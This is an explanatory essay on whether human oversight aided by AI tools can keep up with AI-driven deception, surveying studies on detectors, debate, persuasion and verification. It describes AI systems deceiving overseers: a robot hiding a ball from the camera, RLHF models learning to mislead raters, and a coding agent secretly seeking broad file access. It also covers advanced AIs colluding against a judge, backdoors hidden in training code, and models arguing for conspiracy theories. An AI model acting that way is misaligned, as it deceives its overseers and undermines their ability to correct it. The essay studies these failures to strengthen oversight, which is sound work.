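# Can human oversight with AI assistance keep pace with AI-driven deception?

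## What would it mean for oversight to keep pace with deception?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, or a system acting for a person, decides whether to accept what an AI says or does. Deception undermines that decision. An AI system can cause false beliefs because someone directs it to, as when a fraudster clones a manager's voice, or because its training rewarded behaviour that only looked successful. AI can also help people catch falsehoods. Programs now check claims, point out flaws in other programs' work, warn users during a conversation and screen recordings for signs that they are synthetic. Whether overseers with such help can keep up as deception improves is disputed.

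*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that as AI takes over more of the work of building software, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly. *AI tools for collective epistemics*, also from Forethought, sketches some of these tools: a program that marks persuasive but misleading sentences, another that shows a speaker's track record on a topic, and another that traces a claim to its origin. If such tools made it easy to see who deserves trust, people would have more reason to be honest, and honesty might become the norm. Simpler defences are already widely used. Banks use AI to flag fraudulent transactions within milliseconds, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025).

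Sceptics answer that deceivers can adapt to each new defence. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who also runs a detection company, told Scientific American in *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that blocking one known fake image achieves little when its maker can produce a hundred more within thirty seconds. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes a related weakness in media detectors, ranking speech from generators they have not encountered as the field's hardest problem. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) calls for better detectors to match the pace of synthesis.

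Much of the disagreement is about whether overseers or deceptive AIs will discover new tricks first. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes that developers train one AI to persuade people of falsehoods, have another work out which techniques succeeded, and train a detector to recognise them. Developers would then release the detector but keep the persuader out of use, which should leave overseers "a few steps ahead". A commenter on the post objected that the research would give the same techniques to criminals and autocrats, and that learning to resist a technique may be no easier than learning to use it. The plan also depends on the persuader finding roughly the same tricks as a real deceptive AI would, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

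### Two settings

The word "oversight" covers two different situations. In one, a developer or user oversees an AI that may itself deceive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) retells a case in which developers used human feedback to train an AI to pick up a ball. The AI instead learned to hide the ball from the camera with its hand, so that it seemed to have succeeded. The people giving feedback saw only the camera's picture, but they controlled everything else and could add a second camera, run the attempt again, withhold the reward, retrain the system or decline to release it.

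Developers can also question such a system in ways that no human suspect would tolerate. Suppose a coding AI gives an innocent reason for how it wrote a program, but the overseer suspects it wanted to plant a security hole. Davidson suggests setting the same task again in a slightly changed codebase, where the same code would no longer open the hole. If the AI now writes something different, its stated reason was probably false. The overseer can repeat this with as many variations as the budget allows. Users of a finished product, however, usually see only the conversation and can only accept or refuse the AI's output.

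In the other situation, members of the public face people who use AI to deceive. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million during a video call in which several colleagues were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* (2026) recounts that the fraud surfaced weeks later, when the accounts did not reconcile. The employee could see faces, hear voices and read the request, but could not inspect the software behind the faces or run the call again. The remaining options were to hang up and ring a colleague on a known number, or to ask something that only the real colleague would know. An executive at Ferrari stopped a similar attempt by asking such a question.

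These differences limit how well evidence from one case applies to the other. Developers worry most about an AI more capable than anyone who checks it, but they can test it many times before they rely on it. A fraudster may be no cleverer than the victim, but chooses whom to target and when, and can fail with hundreds of people and lose little. A tool that spots synthetic faces won't help a developer find a hidden security hole, and retraining an AI doesn't protect someone on the phone with a fraudster.

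### Deception, manipulation, persuasion and error

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an AI broker advises a client choosing among three funds, one of which earns the broker a high fee. The table uses this scenario to distinguish the terms, but the broker's conduct there is hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | What the broker does |
|---|---|---|
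| Honest persuasion | Open influence through reasons and evidence | Sets out the odds and fees of all three funds and argues for one |
| Manipulation | Influence that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases, whether or not each statement is false | Presses the client to choose within a minute, so that she has no time to compare |
| Deception | Causing someone to hold a false belief in order to serve a goal | Tells her that all three funds charge the same fee |
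| Plain error | A false statement that serves no goal | Misreads the table and quotes the wrong fee |

Researchers commonly treat deception as one kind of manipulation because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains, manipulation need not involve a false belief. For example, a hurried client may believe nothing untrue and still choose badly.

Intent is more contentious. In ordinary speech, deception requires intent, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* keeps that requirement in its proposed legal definition. Two surveys that share a title drop it. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and that arise because the system optimises for something other than truth. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it as signals that lead the receiver into false beliefs and into actions that benefit the system. Neither definition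 depends on whether an AI is conscious or has beliefs of its own, so an overseer who cannot settle those questions can still use them.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) concedes that a definition of deception without intent covers more than people ordinarily call deception, and that experimenters often cannot tell whether a falsehood was strategic. The practical test is whether the falsehood changes when the goal does. Experimenters can move the high fee to a different fund and ask the broker again. If its false statements now favour that fund, it was making them to earn the fee. If it misreads the same line of the table as before, it probably just made a mistake.

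A harder case is a broker that says nothing false. It tells the client that the fund has the highest possible payoff of the three, that it did well last year and that many investors hold it. The broker leaves out the fee and the poor odds of reaching that payoff, and the client concludes that the fund is her best choice. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression paltering. They distinguish it from lying by omission, where the speaker passively leaves something out, and from lying by commission, where the speaker says something false.

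Some definitions would not count the broker's conduct as deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes deception as, generally, "successfully claiming false things to be true or vice versa", and this broker has claimed nothing false. The definition in the table does count it, because the client holds a false belief and that belief earns the broker its fee. That seems right, since she is as badly off as if the broker had lied to her.

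Every speaker chooses what to include, so a definition of deception that condemned all selection would be useless. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instead requires evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. By that standard, it is not deceptive to shorten an answer, protect someone's private details, openly decline to disclose something, or argue confidently for a position. The overseer therefore has to ask what the listener will conclude and which missing fact would change her decision, which is much harder than checking individual sentences. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warns that fact-checkers cannot flag individual claims that are accurate, and that AI systems built to monitor for deception may have the same trouble. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, is attractive partly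 because each AI has a motive to bring up facts the other has left out.

### The assistant and its faults

Assisted oversight involves three parties. The deceiver is an AI, or a person using one. The overseer must decide whether to accept what the deceiver says or does. The assistant is an AI that helps the overseer check.

*LLM Wardens* gives a simple example of this arrangement. In one scenario, a user chats with a coding agent about setting up a website, and the agent secretly aims to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. A second AI, the warden, reads the whole conversation but not the agent's private reasoning. After each of the agent's messages, the warden either sends the user a private note or stays silent. It cannot block anything. The user can ignore the note, refuse the request, or offer a single file instead of the whole directory. Because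 such an adviser leaves the decision to the human, its value depends on whether the human is right to trust it.

The simplest reason to doubt that is that developers may have no reliable way to tell good advice from bad. Forethought notes that coding tools improved quickly partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, but that nobody has a comparable test for whether an explanation clarifies an issue or merely satisfies the reader. Training an assistant on human approval where no such test exists could make it persuasive without making it accurate. Wei Dai, commenting on Davidson's proposal, raised a similar problem about philosophical topics, where there is no agreed list of true and false statements to train a detector on.

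Someone may also have built the assistant to mislead. A company or government could offer a seemingly neutral fact-checker, win the public's trust early and then use the tool to promote itself over its rivals. Forethought worries about this, and about a milder version in which a mediocre tool reaches the public first and commercial incentives keep it in place.

The assistant might even side with the deceiver. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, acknowledge that advanced AIs in a debate might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other. Davidson has the same concern about detectors: recognising the subtlest manipulation may take a very advanced AI, which is also more likely to collude. He suggests running limited detectors alongside advanced ones and having people check random samples of their output. Sampling works only where a human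 can recognise the technique once someone has pointed it out. If a detector relies on patterns that no human understands, the overseer again has to trust an AI's judgment without being able to check it.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

An honest and competent assistant still passes some deceptive items (misses) and flags some honest ones (false alarms). How much trouble each kind of mistake causes depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are deceptive.

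Take 10,000 messages, of which 1% are deceptive. A detector catches 90% of the deceptive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged messages only 90, or about 15%, are deceptive. The detector is good at recognising deception, and yet more than five of every six flags are wrong, simply because honest messages are so much more common. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of deceptive items that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest items that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

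$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

With the same detector, two thirds of the flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%, but fewer than one in fifty would be correct at 0.1%.

The flags still have some value at 15%. A flagged message is fifteen times as likely to be deceptive as a message picked at random, and only about one in 940 of the passed messages is deceptive. The detector is therefore reasonably good for choosing what a person should look at next, but it would do great damage if it deleted messages by itself. False flags can also make it less useful. Farid compares a tool that keeps calling real people fake to car alarms on the street, which everyone has learned to ignore.

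### Four measures of keeping pace

A single accuracy percentage is a poor measure of oversight. The detector above classifies 9,495 of 10,000 messages correctly, or about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would get about 99% right. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend reporting both the share of attacks that fail before the target complies and the share of honest interactions that go ahead undisturbed. Both are needed because a system that challenged every caller would score perfectly on attacks while disrupting every honest call. They also recommend a comparison group without the defence, because some targets would have refused anyway. The same reasoning applies when a developer uses a critic, an AI that points out flaws in another AI's work. The critic should be judged by how often the developer makes the right decision with it,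 compared with working alone.

Oversight takes reviewers' time and computing power, and it burdens honest people. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged message, the 585 flags take almost 98 hours, against nearly 1,700 hours to read everything. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. Ho and colleagues argue that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Restricting checks to such moments also raises the base rate of deception among the items checked, so a larger share of the flags are correct. Some burdens aren't measured in hours, such as the loss of privacy when a tool has to read a whole conversation to judge it.

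Delay matters because a correct answer can arrive too late. Ho and colleagues measure it as the time of the victim's decision minus the time of the intervention, so the number is positive when the warning comes first. For Arup it was negative, because the intervention came weeks after the decision. Delay also does harm in public debate, which has no single moment of decision. *It's almost impossible to tell what's real online anymore*, in The Straits Times, reports that during the Iran war news outlets spent several days comparing satellite images, witness reports and expert opinion before they could suggest that the United States had bombed a girls' school. In the meantime, the people who repost are those who do not check first. For a developer, the deadline is when training rewards the deceptive behaviour or when the system goes into use.

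The remaining measure is whether accuracy holds as the deceiver grows stronger, without oversight becoming too expensive or slow. A single test score cannot show this. Engels and colleagues treat the chance of successful oversight as a function of the overseer's capability and that of the system it oversees, which lets researchers study what happens as the gap widens. A deceiver can also improve without becoming more capable, by learning what the defence looks for. Ho and colleagues therefore want evaluators to hold a defence fixed and try new attacks against it. This shows how quickly a particular tool becomes less effective, but finding out whether defenders can keep up by updating their tools requires a test in which both sides improve.

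Reviewers can easily overlook a decline of this kind. Suppose deceivers adapt until the detector catches only 60 of the 100 deceptive messages instead of 90. Misses rise from 10 to 40, but flags fall only from 585 to 555 because most of them were false alarms, so the reviewers' work would look much the same. To notice the change reliably, someone would have to plant known deceptive messages among the rest and count how many got through.

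## How well do people resist a deceptive AI without help?

To judge how much an assistant helps people detect deception, we need to know how well they detect it alone. Psychologists have long studied this with human liars. In a typical experiment, some people lie, others tell the truth, and strangers with no training and no means of checking decide which is which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

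Those two figures differ because judges tend to believe people. They called about 57% of statements true, according to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. This tendency does little harm where most statements are honest, but it makes lies harder to catch. If these judges reviewed the 10,000 messages in the earlier example, 1% of which are deceptive, they would flag 47 deceptive messages and 3,861 honest ones. About 1.2% of their flags would be correct, compared with 1% if they flagged messages at random.

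Professional experience makes little difference in detecting lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists average between 53% and 55% accuracy, much like novices. People may do poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than honest speakers who didn't. If so, a fluent and apparently knowledgeable AI starts with an advantage, whether or not what it writes is true.

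These experiments mostly involve brief encounters with strangers. A person who uses the same AI every day could in principle learn how far to trust it. But Bond and DePaulo mention that the psychologist Paul Ekman blamed poor lie detection partly on inadequate feedback, since people who believe a lie often never find out.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie, but warned participants only that the adviser might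 not always be correct.

Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Experiments 1 and 2 used a question on which the participant had felt unsure, and the adviser's answer was as likely to be right as wrong. Experiment 3 used a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

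| Final question | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

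People relied less on an adviser that had misled them only when they were given feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 3 did slightly better than the always-right one (48% against 38%), though that difference could easily be chance. Even with feedback, 61% of participants in Experiment 1 sided with the adviser on a question they were unsure about, just after seeing it fail four times out of four.

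On that last question, the adviser talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer that they had been almost certain of. An adviser with the same record persuaded 38% when participants had no feedback to confirm that record. The 67% is usually quoted as evidence that people can learn to trust a helpful AI, but the adviser was no longer being helpful on that question. Relying on an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable and would usually help, but it also means that a deceptive AI could behave well until people trusted it and then mislead them when it mattered.

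Participants without feedback had some ability to tell true claims from false ones. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded 81% of people if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was not. People often rejected a false claim but did not then distrust the adviser that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

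Even participants who knew the adviser was wrong could not tell whether its errors were honest or meant to mislead. On a seven-point scale, participants in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser 5.7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead. A developer who mistakes deception for an honest error may correct that error and keep using a system that will deceive again.

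Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. A human adviser's record made no clear difference. When the AI disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% came to agree with it. Trust in these systems seems to start high and fall only after visible failures.

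Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics or logic gave more accurate answers at the outset but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that following the argument closely matters more than background knowledge. The AI also succeeded more often when it opened with flattery, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say that it caused people to change their answers.

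A professional overseer might do better than these participants, who earned nothing extra for correct answers and in the first three experiments were all students at one American university. They also had only five short conversations in one sitting. None of this explains the difference between the groups with and without feedback, because Experiment 3 assigned people to those groups at random.

### When nobody knows the right answer

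Feedback of this kind is hard to get in real oversight. People mostly consult an AI about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late, a failed job application can have many causes besides a bad cover letter, and some historical or political questions are never settled. An overseer without this feedback resembles the participants in Experiment 2, who followed a consistently wrong adviser as readily as a consistently right one.

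Developers face an additional problem because they use human judgments to train AI systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a system more likely to give answers that people rate highly, so it can reward work that only looks good, as it did with the AI that hid the ball. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

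Nobody had told that model to deceive, whereas Jones and colleagues instructed theirs to argue for falsehoods. The 2024 figures come from models much weaker than current ones, so they shouldn't be used to estimate today's error rates. The mechanism doesn't depend on those particular models, though, because any system rewarded for approval learns from its overseer's mistakes what the overseer will fail to notice.

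Developers can create some feedback by planting tasks with known answers, which can also reveal a rise in misses. This works less well if the AI can recognise the planted tasks, because it could do those honestly and build the kind of track record that made the adviser in Experiment 3 so persuasive.

### Conspiracy theories and their correction

A patient person can work out the answer to a physics puzzle, but much real deception concerns events that the listener cannot check during a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the conspiracy paper mentioned earlier, studied such claims with 3,996 American participants. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers admitted only people who answered between 25 and 75.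 An AI then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

In Study 1, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all safeguards. They used the ordinary version in Studies 2 and 3, and four leading models from different companies in Study 4. They told the model in Study 3 to use only accurate and truthful arguments, but allowed the models in the other three studies to invent evidence.

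| AI | Average change when arguing for the theory | Average change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at spreading a false belief as at reducing one. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it.

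Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left it roughly as good at debunking as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI failed to promote the theory, often because the accurate facts it had begun to present led it to argue the opposite side. When it did promote the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the ordinary model. Its remaining influence came mostly from paltering, or misleading with true statements. Only about 6% of its claims for the conspiracy were plainly false, compared with 23% for the ordinary model.

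One model in Study 4 behaved as though it already had such an instruction. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build this resistance into a capable model. It protects the people who use that model, but a propagandist can choose another. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, and most of the claims Gemini and Grok made for it were false.

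Costello and colleagues also tested whether the AI's effect on belief could be reversed. Participants who had talked with the conspiracy-promoting AI read a notice that it had probably given them false information, then talked with a second AI that rebutted its false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The correction worked in the other studies too.

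This is good evidence that people don't cling to a false belief merely because an AI persuaded them of it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately, and the second AI could see the whole conversation, including the secret instructions to mislead. Outside an experiment, somebody has to suspect the deception first, and by then the person may have shared the story or sent the money. An assistant that warned people during the conversation would avoid this delay, but it would have to recognise the deception without seeing the instructions behind it.

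### Why AI is so persuasive

People's experience with skilled human persuaders may not prepare them for a deceptive AI. In 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found AI more persuasive than expert humans. Three of their four studies concerned British policy proposals, which have no correct answer, so those studies measure persuasion in general, whether honest or not.

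The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Several leading AI models still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 8.2 points further than the public. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had outperformed them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

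The AI did better than the coached debaters except when the researchers held it to about the debaters' speed and message length. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. Under the limits, it took roughly 90 seconds and wrote about 55 words per reply, and the number of factual claims it made in each conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

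The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), which is a problem for anyone who relies on listeners to notice falsehoods. People who receive 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them, and the number of claims may make the case look strong.

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies is therefore a plausible safeguard, at least for a developer or employer who controls the system, though not for someone talking to a fraudster's AI. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Even the slowed AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A short answer may also omit the evidence that an overseer needs to check it.

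In the fourth study, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline may be somewhat reassuring for public opinion, but it would help less when an overseer has to approve a payment or a new system soon after being persuaded.

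### Does the truth have an advantage?

If true claims persuaded much better than false ones under the same conditions, open argument would give people some protection by itself. Differences in how sure people were at the start explain the apparent contradictions in the evidence for this truth advantage.

Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Among people who had been 50% confident in their original answer, the AI was only about one percentage point more successful when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, because more confident people were harder to mislead when they were right but nearly as easy to correct when they were wrong. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, which is probably one reason they found no consistent advantage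 for the truth in average belief.

However, confidence does not reliably protect people from deception. Jones's participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and on such questions the truth had almost no advantage.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. In Costello's Study 1, the average shifts were similar in both directions, but 16% of those who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This may mean that only good evidence changes minds completely. Part of the difference could also come from the scale, since participants started at 55 on average and had more room to move down than up.

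Study 4 found a much clearer difference in what people were willing to say in public. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points after any model argued for it, and even that rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they publish because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. An overseer who must sign off on a decision might be cautious for the same reason, though a private user who believes the answer would not be.

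The advantage seems to come from argument rather than from the true answer looking more plausible. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint naming an answer. Without feedback, true hints persuaded 25% of those who had disagreed, while false hints persuaded 32%. The truth did better only when people could discuss the question, perhaps because discussion exposes weak reasoning.

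Some of the advantage also came from the AI conceding. When Jones and colleagues assigned an AI a false answer, it conceded to the participant in 8% of conversations, compared with one in 1,467 when they assigned it a true answer. Nearly half of the concessions came from one question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter must be half its day-10 size on day 9, but some AIs had to argue for day 5, and GPT-4.5 abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. GPT-5, which replaced it in Experiment 4, never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and several others like it. Eleven of the original 30 questions produced no concessions, so some falsehoods are evidently much easier to defend than others.

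## Is a false claim easier to expose than to make?

People who judge claims poorly on their own might do much better with an assistant that shows them where to look. How much better depends partly on whether exposing a falsehood takes less skill than making one. If it does, an overseer and an assistant could expose a deceiver more capable than either of them. If it takes more skill, the assistant has to be more capable than the deceiver, and the overseer then has to worry that the assistant is deceiving them.

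Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In December 2022, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that AI systems do most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating the results. The plan depends on the principle that judging work is easier than producing it, which Leike considers very general.

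### Leike's examples

His most precise example is NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether a given Sudoku grid can be completed. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

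Leike's other examples are less formal. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers judge their staff without redoing all the work. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours for four people to review. Yet he says reviewing committees agree with each other on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

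The peer review figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would make the same decision on 62.5% of them on average. Committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

Leike has a better argument about safety research in particular. If judging this research were no easier than doing it, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. So anyone who thinks human researchers can make progress together must also think they can evaluate each other's work. But human colleagues are mostly trying to get things right. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a reviewer may catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss those the employee is hiding. The review still works if the reviewer has other reasons to trust the employee, but such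 reasons may be harder to find with an AI.

Leike himself lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether encrypted data contains one. He also warns that work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. For example, someone who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. A reviewer who doesn't know about this trick could read the training code and see nothing wrong. If the code might be dangerous to run, the reviewer can't test it by running it either, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw.

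Another difficulty in applying his principle to deception is that his examples compare judging good work with producing it, while a deceiver only has to produce something that passes for good work. The broker described earlier can claim in one sentence that all three funds charge the same fee, but looking up the fees takes longer. In this literal sense, many false claims are easier to make than to expose. An overseer can tolerate this as long as they have the time and resources to expose the important ones.

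### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputed the principle itself in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The problems in NP all have answers that are easy to check, so in his view NP supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

He offered a counterexample from outside NP. A program halts if it eventually stops by itself. Writing one that halts is easy, since it can be a single instruction to print a word. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program may not show whether it halts, because one that is still going after a year could stop the next day.

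Several commenters replied that this impossibility concerns a method that must work for every program. Many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program with no loops or recursion obviously halts. An overseer can refuse a baffling program and ask for a clearer one. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile measures 6.0000001 inches, the person who asked can request a taller one instead of finding a better ruler.

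Sending work back helps when the work is visibly unclear, but not when it only looks clear, which is what a competent deceiver would supply. The commenter who proposed it accepted that a program could contain a subtle trick, but expected that someone could point it out. Similarly, another comment in the thread says that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. A defender has to search everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker can put all their effort into hiding. An AI assistant could do most of that searching and leave the overseer only the confirmation.

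In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to how easy checking is. He guessed that Christiano considers checking generally easy and therefore expects delegating safety research to AI to work. Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. Several commenters said he had misdescribed Christiano's view. One objected that "easier than making" is a different claim from "easy". A refrigerator may have defects that its buyer never notices, but buying it is still much easier than building a better one.

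The commenter is right about refrigerators, because a mediocre one does little harm. Whether checking is easy enough matters more with an AI that might deceive. Wentworth argued that delegation fails if safety depends on even one property that nobody can verify, and he named strategic deception as a likely example.

### What a witness can settle

Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 takes a few seconds. Finding the factors of 10,403 by trying each prime in turn takes 26 divisions, because its smallest factor, 101, is the 26th prime. Checking that 101 is a factor takes only one division. The gap between finding and checking is far wider for larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

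The factor is a witness, a short piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to check. The overseer doesn't need to trust the assistant that supplies it, because the division comes out the same even if the assistant is dishonest or right by accident. A witness therefore avoids much of the problem of trusting the assistant, at least when the assistant says that something is wrong.

Claims that nothing is wrong are different. Let *x* be a piece of work, *w* a possible piece of evidence against it, and *V* a quick check that gives 1 if *w* really does reveal a flaw and 0 otherwise. Then

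$$x \text{ is flawed} \iff \exists w:\ V(x,w)=1$$

$$x \text{ is sound} \iff \forall w:\ V(x,w)=0$$

The first line needs one *w* that passes the check. The second covers every possible *w*.

| Work | What would show a flaw | What "no flaw" has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| A program | One input on which it fails | Every input it could receive |
| A broker's advice | One undisclosed fee that changes the choice | Every fact that could change the choice |
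| A research report | One result that disappears when someone corrects a mistake | Every step from the data to the conclusion |

*The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Schneier, 2016) quotes Cormac Herley as saying that observation can show a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which took engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly check that it works. Using the site doesn't show that it has no backdoor.

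Sometimes a claim that nothing is wrong does have a short proof. For example, no whole number from 2 to 100 divides 10,403. A checker could confirm this by trying all 25 primes in that range, but it is faster to use the fact that 10,403 is 101 times 103. Every number has only one set of prime factors, so if 101 and 103 are both prime, no whole number from 2 to 100 can divide 10,403. Confirming that they are prime takes four divisions each, so the proof takes eight divisions and one multiplication.

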